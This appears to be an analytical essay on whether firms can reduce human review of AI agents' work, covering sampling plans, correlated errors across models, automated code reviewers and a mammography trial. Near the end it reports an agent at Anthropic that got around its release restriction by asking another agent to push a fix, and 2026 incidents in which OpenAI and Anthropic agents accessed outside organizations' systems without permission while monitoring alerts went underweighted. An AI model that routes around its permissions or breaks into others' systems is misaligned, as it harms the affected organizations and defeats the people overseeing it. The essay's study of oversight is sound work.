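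A firm can avoid these problems by continuing to audit a random sample of finished work. Lijo recommends that auditors not know whether an AI helped with the work, and counts anything the task's owner would send back as a defect. The audits can happen after release, so they don't have to delay the work. But a firm that stopped review to save money will still have to pay for audits that mostly find no defects.

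### Why an old record loses value

A clean record is evidence about one agent doing one mix of work. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose the subscription firm's agent gets 0.5% of ordinary tasks and 5% of refund tasks wrong. If refunds make up one task in twenty, the average error rate is about 0.7%. If they grow to three in ten, it rises to 1.85%, which is above break-even, although the agent hasn't changed.

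A random sample of 300 tasks would contain only about 15 refund tasks. Even if all 15 audits were clean, the firm couldn't rule out a 30% error rate on refunds. It would have to audit refund tasks separately. Because an escaped refund error costs $20,000 in the earlier example, the firm would need about 3,000 clean audits to justify ending its review of refunds.

New tools can have a similar effect. If an agent that could only propose changes to billing code gains the ability to issue refunds, its old record will contain no errors in issuing them.

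Replacing the model weakens the record further. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program seems to be to run it for a long time. A new model changes far more than a repair does. They also consider how far a series of past successes supports the next product from the same source. If n products have all met the standard and an observer had no earlier opinion, the chance that the next one will meet it too is

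(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After five good models in a row, the subscription firm should still assume a one-in-seven chance that the sixth won't be good enough. Even that estimate is probably optimistic, because the formula treats the models as comparable. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers have no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are.

### Dodge's sampling plan

In 1943 Harold Dodge, a quality-control engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a continuous sampling plan that let factories inspect fewer items without assuming that quality would stay good. The inspector first checks every item as it comes off the production line, until a set number in a row are sound. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) calls this number the clearing number. The inspector then checks only a fraction of the items, and goes back to checking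 every item as soon as one turns out to be defective.

The plan is meant to hold the share of defective items that get through to a chosen low figure (Mikami, 1956, *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*). If quality worsens, inspectors find defects more often and so spend more time checking every item. *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan* (Shankar and Mohapatra) has tables for choosing the clearing number and sampling fraction that meet a given limit.

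Suppose the subscription firm sets a clearing number of 300 and then reviews a random 5% of tasks before they take effect. With clearing number i, sampled fraction f, base error rate p and detection rate d, the share of tasks that people review in the long run is

f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p × d)ⁱ).

| Base error rate | Share of tasks reviewed | Cost of reviews per day | Escaped errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|
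| 5% | 99.8% | $199,600 | 201 |
| 1.67% | 52% | $103,500 | 115 |
| 1% | 24% | $48,500 | 85 |
| 0.1% | 6% | $11,900 | 10 |

The firm therefore reviews almost everything when the agent is bad and very little when it is good, without knowing the error rate. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reviews prevent only about $700 of loss a day, so the firm pays about $11,000 a day to find out if something changes.

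Suppose a new model then raises the error rate from 0.1% to 5%. On average, the firm would catch the first error after 33 reviews, or 667 tasks, which is less than two hours of work. About 33 errors would have occurred by then. A firm with no review would lose $1 million a day until someone noticed the problem another way.

A clean run of 300 tasks is weaker evidence here than in a single planned audit, because the firm keeps checking until it gets one. An agent whose error rate is exactly break-even would produce such a run after about 1,900 tasks on average. Most of the protection comes from returning to full checking when an error turns up, which works only if the firm still can. At 20 minutes per review, the subscription firm needs about 420 full-time reviewers to check everything and about 21 to check 5%. If it has let the other 400 go, it will have to either stop the agents after an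 error or ignore the plan.

The limit on defects also holds only if reviewers catch every error. In that case, the firm's plan would let through at most about 0.5% wrong outputs on average, however high the error rate, provided it was steady. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, there is no such limit, because even full review misses the other 40%. Reviewers may miss more than that when they rarely see an error.

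Sampling is little help against a very rare and expensive error. If a $2 million error occurs once in a million tasks, the firm's 5% sample would take about nine years on average to catch one. By then, about 33 such errors would have cost about $66 million in total.

Finally, Dodge's limit assumes statistical control, which means that every item has the same chance of being defective and defects occur independently. Derman, Johns and Lieberman's *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* derives limits for modified versions of the plan without that assumption. Software errors often violate the assumption. If one fault produced 20 wrong outputs within a few minutes, the subscription firm's sample would have a 54% chance of missing them all, although it would almost certainly catch at least one if the fault produced 200.

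## What changes when many errors have the same cause?

The break-even formula treats each error as a separate event, but in a common-cause failure, one fault produces many errors. AI agents are exposed to these failures because firms often run many copies of one model with the same instructions and tools.

### Two firms with the same error rate

Two versions of the subscription firm, with invented figures, both have a base error rate of 0.1% and lose an average of $20,000 a day if nobody checks. In the first, about ten unrelated errors occur each day. In the second, the agents usually make no errors, but on one day in 1,000 every task fails, which costs $20 million.

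Suppose each firm has people review a random 1% of tasks before they take effect, which costs it $2,000 a day. At the first firm, the sample contains an error about once every ten days, and the reviewer notices it 60% of the time. The reviews save $120 a day, so the firm should stop them.

Suppose each review at the second firm on a bad day has an independent 60% chance of noticing the fault, and the firm stops its agents as soon as a reviewer does. Each task then has a 0.6% chance of leading a reviewer to notice the fault, so the firm stops its agents after about 170 tasks on average. It avoids the other 9,830 errors and saves about $19.7 million. Averaged over 1,000 days, the reviews save $19,700 a day and cost $2,000 a day.

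| Reviews per day | Cost per day | Saving per day, unrelated errors | Saving per day, one shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 | $12 | $16,700 |
| 40 | $800 | $48 | $19,200 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $120 | $19,700 |
| 500 | $10,000 | $600 | $19,900 |
| 10,000 | $200,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 |

At the first firm, every dollar spent on review saves six cents, however many reviews the firm buys, so Deming's all-or-none rule applies and the firm should review nothing. At the second firm, the first ten reviews a day bring most of the benefit, and the best number is about 41. Reviewing everything would cost ten times what it saves. A small sample is valuable there because the firm learns about all its tasks from checking one. The break-even formula omits this benefit because it includes only the loss on the task under review.

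A manager would struggle to tell which of the two firms they were running, because the second firm has a 69% chance of going a year without a bad day, and its audits in such a year would find no errors. Yet the 1% sample would pay for itself even if a bad day came only once in 27 years.

### When a sample gives no warning

The $19,700 figure is based on the assumption that each review is an independent chance to notice the fault. But reviewers may all know what to look for, or none of them may. For example, if an agent treats every month as thirty days long when it calculates refunds, reviewers who count the days will catch the error on the first refund they see, and those who don't will approve every refund.

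Suppose there is a 60% chance that the firm's reviewers recognize the fault. If they do, they stop the agents after about 100 tasks. If they don't, all 10,000 errors escape. The average saving is about $11,900 a day, still six times the cost of the reviews. However, the firm now has a 40% chance of losing the full $20 million on a bad day, and more reviews by the same people would not reduce that chance. If nobody can recognize the fault, the reviews save nothing.

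The warning must also come in time. If the agents work around the clock, they finish about 420 tasks an hour, so each hour of delay on a bad day costs about $830,000. Review would save nothing if reviewers read the sample the next morning, or if an agent sent out all 10,000 refunds in one batch before anyone had looked at the first.

Another objection is that if every task is failing, people will notice without a reviewer. If complaints and crashes would stop the agents after 1,000 tasks anyway, the 1% sample saves only about $1,700 a day, less than it costs. Sampling is worth most for faults that would otherwise stay hidden for a long time.

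### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. Engineers once hoped this would protect critical software. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such failures are independent. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more. All but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often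 as expected if failures were independent, and on two tests eight versions failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four of the programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility is that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If that also holds for AI agents, the errors that remain after testing will be more likely to be shared by several agents than the errors the tests removed.

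Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper claimed only that voting may add less reliability than the independence calculation predicts, not that voting is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the first 200 tests. Of these, 27 never failed in the next million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many agents had made the same mistake in geometry. They used the circle that passes through three points where the task called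 for the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several of the agent systems.

### Do language models share their mistakes?

The second firm's bad day happens only if one model fails at many different tasks together. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali found no such groups when the model answered each question independently. They appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices) or the worked examples in the prompt. The result comes from a multiple-choice benchmark, but it suggests that a firm should look for common causes in whatever its agents share, such as their standing instructions.

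Most other research examines whether different models fail at the same task, which matters when one model reviews another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models on the other leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

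On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies, after Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. More accurate models agreed on their wrong answers more often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

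Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. The basic formula is

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probabilities the models give to each answer. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. As agents improve, another model may therefore become less likely to catch the errors they still make.

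Research from 2026 mostly suggests that different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

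These figures may overstate how many blind spots the models share. If a question has one tempting wrong answer, models can choose it without having learned the same misconception. The answer key may also be debatable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two different kinds of AI judge made similar errors, but lists disagreement among the human raters and unstated grading conventions as possible reasons. In forecasting, a surprising outcome tends to make everyone wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from an earlier study.

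### When one model reviews another

An automated reviewer can score well in general and still miss the errors made by the model whose work it reviews. Suppose ten of the subscription firm's daily errors come from misunderstandings that the agent and the automated reviewer share. The reviewer misses all ten and catches 90% of the others. As the agent improves, it makes fewer of the other errors, but the ten shared ones remain.

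| Base error rate | Errors per day | Caught by automated review | Detection rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 441 | 88% | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 81 | 81% | 19 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0 | 0% | 10 |

The number of escaped errors keeps falling, so the firm is better off with the better agent. But the automated reviewer's detection rate drops from 88% to zero even though the reviewer hasn't changed. A firm that measured the rate when its agents were worse would trust the reviewer far too much.

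When one AI grades another, shared mistakes also distort the measured error rate. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. The judge model approved wrong answers that matched its own, which made less accurate models look better than they were. It also rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong, which made more accurate models look worse. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers and found that the judges favored models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the Qwen model 41%. Goel and colleagues could not show that similarity caused the bias, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to others without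 making it less capable.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a reviewer from another developer catches more errors. The study planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI model. Two reviews by that same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another developer's best model found 56.7%, or 21 more errors. But this combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's best model, so that model may just be a stronger reviewer. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than the original model reviewing its own work in a fresh session.

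Song's study is small, and its records of the same-model reviews are incomplete. It also can't show whether a model overlooks the mistakes it tends to make, because the errors were planted rather than made by the author model.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the models' own errors. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, wrote programs for 116 recent contest problems. A reviewer then read each program without running it and submitted a final version.

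| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke thirteen. Claude greatly improved Codex's programs, but Claude alone still solved slightly more problems than the pair, at about half the cost. The results fit the explanation that Claude was simply better at these problems, and they are no evidence that a model reviews well just because it differs from the one that wrote the code. They also suggest that an automated reviewer allowed to rewrite code can add errors, although in practice a firm would test the result before merging it.

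Codex raised its score from 71.6% to 84.5% by rereading its own programs, so many of its errors were slips it could fix on a second look. Claude fixed three of its own programs but broke three others. A model that reviews its own work can correct random slips, but it is less likely to correct a misunderstanding that it repeats every time.

Human reviewers can also share an agent's misunderstanding, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers had misunderstandings in common. But errors with a common cause probably make up a larger share of those that get past an automated reviewer, so having people check a small sample of the work that software has already approved may be more valuable than you would expect from its catch rate.

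### What different models can buy

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much voting improves reliability when models share mistakes, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a firm would most want a second opinion.

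In Ron and colleagues' tests, voting removed mistakes that only one program made but did little about the mistake that many programs shared. When they let every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures in a million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131. But more than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and which any two sound programs can outvote. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times.

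A firm can also use disagreement as an alarm instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 control system that runs two separately written programs and disconnects if their outputs differ too much. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. This approach works well where stopping is safe. The subscription firm could use it to send people only the tasks on which two models differ, but a mistake that both models make would not be flagged.

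Splitting the work between models usually reduces the loss when one fails. Suppose the second firm gives half its tasks to each of two models, and each model independently fails completely on one day in 1,000. The average loss is still $20,000 a day, but the firm now usually loses $10 million on a bad day instead of $20 million, and bad days are twice as frequent. The firm can also keep working with the other model while it fixes the first. For a firm that could survive a $10 million loss but not a $20 million one, splitting the work may be worth more than any reduction in the average loss. It helps much less if both models are given the same faulty instructions or use the same broken tool.

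### Waymo's cars in a power cut

A shared cause can also overload the people who are supposed to step in. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco shut off traffic signals, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked streets. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. The backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

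The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) summary of a later city hearing. At least three cars directly hindered those services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

Waymo's account fits a common-cause failure, although the cars' errors weren't the main problem. Each car did roughly what Waymo had designed it to do in uncertain situations, but staff could not answer so many requests at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called it an "operational management failure", apparently as opposed to a fault in the cars' software. The power cut also took down cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the overload may not explain every stopped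 car. The cars also got in each other's way. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote staff deal with each car separately.

The subscription firm could have the same problem if its agents referred tasks to a person when unsure. Suppose they normally refer 1% of tasks, or about 100 a day, and the firm employs enough reviewers to handle 130. If the referrals are unrelated, they will exceed 130 on fewer than one day in 500. But if a change in tax law makes the agents unsure about 30% of tasks, they will refer 3,000 in a day, and the reviewers will need more than three weeks to answer them. A firm that bases its staffing on the average number of referrals will therefore have too few reviewers when a single cause affects many tasks at once.

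Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that, days after the power cut, Waymo said it would improve its software to handle outages better. If the update makes the cars request confirmation less often, the next outage is less likely to overwhelm the staff, but the cars will cross more dark traffic signals without a person checking.

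## Are rare and novel failures still caught when no person checks?

Ending human review lets through more rare and novel failures only if reviewers would have caught some of them. A novel failure is a kind of error that neither the tests nor the reviewers were prepared for. Researchers have often counted what reviewers comment on, but know much less about what share of serious errors reviewers find.

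### What code reviewers find and miss

Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, report that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect. At least half concerned maintainability, or how easy the code is to read and change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a similar result from two open-source projects. Of more than 1,400 changes made in response to reviews, 75% concerned maintainability and 25% concerned how the program worked.

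These figures show what reviewers comment on, not what share of the defects they find. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* makes this objection to the 15% figure. If 15 of 100 review comments identify real defects, the code may have contained 15 defects or 150.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) cites the Microsoft paper to argue that human review of agents' code gives no real assurance and that agents should do the reviewing instead. This may be right for many routine changes, but Monperrus presents no new data, and the share of review comments that are about defects can't show that reviewers catch few defects.

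*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews that caught a security defect in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, with reviews that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch defects they could recognize from a few lines of code, such as a wrongly calculated buffer size. They were more likely to miss defects that appear only when the code runs, or that they could recognize only by understanding a larger part of the system, such as how it manages logins.

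*An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) describes a sample of 516 reviews that caught a defect and 374 that missed one. The researchers selected the two groups in order to compare them, so the 58% of reviews that caught a defect is not a detection rate, and it doesn't support the similar 60% figure invented for the subscription firm. Reviewers did better when they took longer and worse when the change touched more directories.

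People can also find faults that simple software cannot. In *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017), three developers reviewed one project and found 19 types of defect, including every type the bug-finding tools found there. The tools could not detect faulty logic or a function that returned the wrong result. But this was one informal review, and the tools were much weaker than today's AI reviewers.

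Reviewers also need practice with the particular code they review. At Microsoft, developers found only 33% of comments on their code useful when the reviewer was new to that part of it, but about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. A firm that stops routine review and calls people in only for an occasional dangerous change may therefore get less useful reviews.

Human reviewers don't catch every failure. Vercel's rolled-back redirect change had passed human review, and Qodo's *Already Fixed Too Late* (2026) describes bugs that developers had to fix after both people and automated tools had reviewed the pull requests. Qodo sells the code reviewer it used for the analysis, so it had an interest in finding such bugs. Incidents like these show only what reviewers missed, because there is usually nothing to report when a reviewer prevents one.

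### A $500 million failure

Suppose that one task in 10 million at the subscription firm would cause a $500 million disaster if nothing stopped it. These figures are invented, like the firm's others. Without review, the average loss would be $50 per task, and at 10,000 tasks a day, a disaster would occur about once every 1,000 days. Leaving ordinary errors aside, a $20 review of each task pays only if reviewers catch more than 40% of such cases.

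| Share of disasters reviewers catch | Loss prevented per task | Net value per task | Net value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $30 | +$10 | +$100,000 |
| 40% | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| 20% | $10 | −$10 | −$100,000 |
| 0% | $0 | −$20 | −$200,000 |

If the firm's base rate of ordinary errors is 0.1%, reviewing for them saves only $1.20 per task. The case for review then depends almost entirely on how well reviewers catch disasters, which the firm will rarely know.

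The first obstacle is how long the test would take. To be 95% confident that reviewers catch more than 40% of disasters, the firm would have to see them catch at least four in a row without a miss, which would take about 11 years. Reviewers who actually catch 60% would pass that test only 13% of the time. For an 80% chance of showing that such reviewers catch more than 40%, the firm would need about 40 cases, or 110 years. Jarmak gives a smaller example in which a sample contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

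If a reviewer notices that a change would expose customers' card details and sends it back, the agent fixes it, and the firm may never work out that the original change would have cost $500 million. The firm's records will therefore include the disasters its reviewers missed but few of those they prevented.

The firm can't use planted errors to measure how well its reviewers catch disasters that nobody has imagined, and it can't assume that their 60% detection rate for ordinary errors applies. The Chromium OS study suggests that reviewers would do worse if the fault depended on how distant parts of the system work together.

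The firm also doesn't know how rare disasters are. If they occurred once in 30 million tasks, the average loss would be under $17 per task, and even perfect reviewers would cost more than they saved.

The 40% figure also holds only if nothing else would stop the disaster. If other safeguards stop half of all disasters, the average remaining loss is $25 per task, and reviewers must catch 80% of the cases that get past those safeguards. If the safeguards stop more than 60%, even a reviewer who catches every remaining case doesn't justify the $20.

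### What is left after human review

Before a merge, tests catch the failures that someone thought to test for. A firm can cover more by testing rules that should always hold, such as "user A can never read user B's data," an example Clinton gives in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Such a test can catch an unexpected fault if someone anticipated the harm it would cause. For example, a rule that no refund may exceed the customer's fee would not catch a refund that was a dollar too small.

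#### Automated review

An automated reviewer can look for faults that no test covers. Anthropic reports that after it introduced its reviewing agents, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The agents found something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines and 31% of those under 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

Software can find some dangerous errors that people would miss. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's login system. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

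The low rate of rejected findings shows that most comments were plausible, although engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it incorrect. The rate doesn't measure how many errors the agents missed. To measure that, a company needs a set of errors it found some other way.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, says the company looked back at bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and estimated that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of them.

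The one-third detection rate applies only to bugs that had escaped whatever checks Anthropic used at the time. These were probably harder to catch than most, so catching a third of them would be a real improvement. But engineers may have designed the new checks with past incidents in mind, and the checks might do worse on the next one. Clinton doesn't say how many of the bugs had passed human review, so we can't tell from the figure whether the software is better or worse than a person.

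If automated review caught a third of the subscription firm's disasters, human reviewers would need to catch 60% of the rest to be worth their cost. But most incidents on a chatbot's website are very different from a $500 million loss, and nobody has measured whether the same fraction applies to such disasters.

Researchers often test automated reviewers by counting how many human comments the software reproduces, according to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026). This is a poor test for rare failures. About 75% of human comments concern maintainability, so software could reproduce most of them without finding a single fault in how the program works. The test also gives no credit for finding faults that the human reviewers missed.

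Monperrus argues that no human reviewer can match an agent's ability to read the whole file, its history and all the tests, then try out a fix. But Monperrus concedes that a language model can miss defects unlike those in its training data and approve the change without comment, whereas a person who is unsure will usually say so. To address this, Monperrus proposes requiring several agents to agree and training them to admit uncertainty. Clinton writes that Anthropic's specialized reviewing agents "do not share biases and blindspots", but the evidence on shared errors between models makes that doubtful, especially if the agents run on the same model.

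#### After release

Monitoring software tracks a running system for crashes, slow responses or unusual traffic. It can detect a new kind of fault if the symptom is familiar, but it is much less useful when a wrong result looks normal. Jarmak warns that monitoring can record failures inside each component but miss those at the boundaries between components. If the subscription firm's refund routine sent an amount in cents and the payment service read it as dollars, both would report success.

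Clinton says Intercom doubled its deployments while its downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%. That is good evidence that visible failures don't have to increase when software approves some of the changes. It is weak evidence about failures that don't take the service down, or about those too rare to have happened yet.

Rollback, which restores an earlier version of the software, limits the damage once someone has noticed a failure. If a $500 million loss builds up evenly over ten days, a rollback after one day prevents 90% of it, but a rollback prevents almost none of the harm if an agent publishes every customer's card details in the first minute. The means of recovery can also fail. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the main data and the data needed to restore it.

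Customers and outsiders may notice failures that the firm's own systems miss, because they see the effects on their own accounts and computers. Some firms, including Anthropic, pay outsiders to report security flaws. But reports made after release often come too late to prevent the first loss.

### Why sorting by risk can miss a new failure

Sorting code by risk, as Vercel and Anthropic do, works well if a firm knows which tasks are dangerous. Suppose all the subscription firm's disasters come from the 5% of tasks that it labels high risk. The average loss per high-risk task is then $1,000, so a $20 review pays for itself if reviewers catch 2% of disasters. The firm can drop review everywhere else.

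If half of the disasters come from tasks labeled low risk, the average loss on a low-risk task is about $26, and review covers its cost only if reviewers catch at least 76% of disasters. The firm would probably still be right to skip those reviews, but about once every 2,000 days a low-risk task would end in disaster with no human reviewer to stop it.

The labels depend on what people already consider dangerous. An automated sorter may label payment code as risky but miss a change that, combined with a recent update elsewhere, makes a logging tool copy card numbers into a public file. The size of a change is no better guide to its risk, as Anthropic's one-line login fault shows.

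Clinton describes a novel failure at Anthropic that a person caught. An agent that investigated incidents could write a fix but not release it. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent, which could write code, to push the fix. Anthropic had restricted what the first agent could do itself but not what it could ask another agent to do. A human review step stopped the fix, and Anthropic now considers an agent's access to other agents when it sets limits.

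This case is the best argument for human review of the final action, whatever led to it, because the reviewer didn't need to foresee that one agent would ask another for help. It is only one example, though, and companies are more likely to write about a check that worked. An automatic rule that no agent may release code without approval from outside the system would also have stopped the fix.

A firm can also have people review a random sample of low-risk changes. Anthropic has people review a sample of its automated approvals, weighted toward riskier changes. That weighting makes sense for known dangers, but it makes the sample less likely to include a novel failure in work that looks harmless.

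### A randomized trial of fewer human readers

Breast cancer screening provides a rare experiment on what happens when people check less. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

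In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, while cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that didn't detect them, either before the next screening or within two years.

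| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target but did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

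This is strong evidence that a well-designed system can need much less human checking without missing many more cases. It is more convincing than the software companies' trials because the researchers randomly chose which women got less human reading, then followed up to see which cancers had already been present or developed later. Software firms have no similar follow-up that would reveal most of the errors they miss.

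But a radiologist still read every mammogram in the AI group, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* makes clear, so the trial did not test ending human review. For most women, it replaced two readers with one who had help from the software. That help may have made up for the missing second reader, so the trial can't show what effect having fewer readers would have had without the software.

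The sorting would have been riskier if low-scoring mammograms had gone unread. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study of the same software, found that only about 45% of interval cancers had received the top score. Some of the rest may not have been visible yet, so a low score wasn't always a mistake. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but it did no better on interval cancers. If an AI code reviewer improved in the same way, it would catch more of the errors that people already catch, but no more of the ones they miss.

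Breast cancer is also a familiar disease, so developers have many past cases to learn from, but they have none for a novel failure. The software in the trial did not cause the cancers, whereas an AI reviewer may share the misunderstanding that led an agent to make an error.

Finally, even interval cancers are common compared with the subscription firm's disaster. The trial recorded about 175 of them in total. To see as many disasters, the firm would have to run 1.75 billion tasks, which would take about 480 years.

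### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to other organizations' systems without permission. The incidents show how long a serious and unfamiliar failure can go unrecognized, even at companies that specialize in AI. They took place in tests, training or other internal use, so they aren't evidence that firms had dropped review because their agents were reliable.

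| Incident | Unauthorized access began | Company linked it to its own agents | Company told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11 | July 20 | July 20 |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | August 11 | September 10 |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | April, in the earliest case | July 24 | From July 27 |

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on July 16 that an intruder had broken into its systems. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on July 19 and connected the two events the next day. By then it had asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of its role when it found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

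Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team noticed unexpected behavior by agents in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call investigated but advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI shut down the affected system and made some repairs. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, four days before the intrusion began.

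The monitoring therefore worked, at least in part, and people looked at what it had found. But OpenAI says the people in charge of incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' behavior was. A human reviewer in the same position might also have let the agents continue.

OpenAI later ran its automated review software on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The agents ran without it during the tests, which were meant to measure what the models could do without safeguards. Like Anthropic's estimate of one-third, this finding was made in hindsight.

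OpenAI has since stopped the test, tightened network access for its research systems and set out plans for more monitoring, including of the models' written reasoning. It is also centralizing its incident response.

#### The Medicare portal

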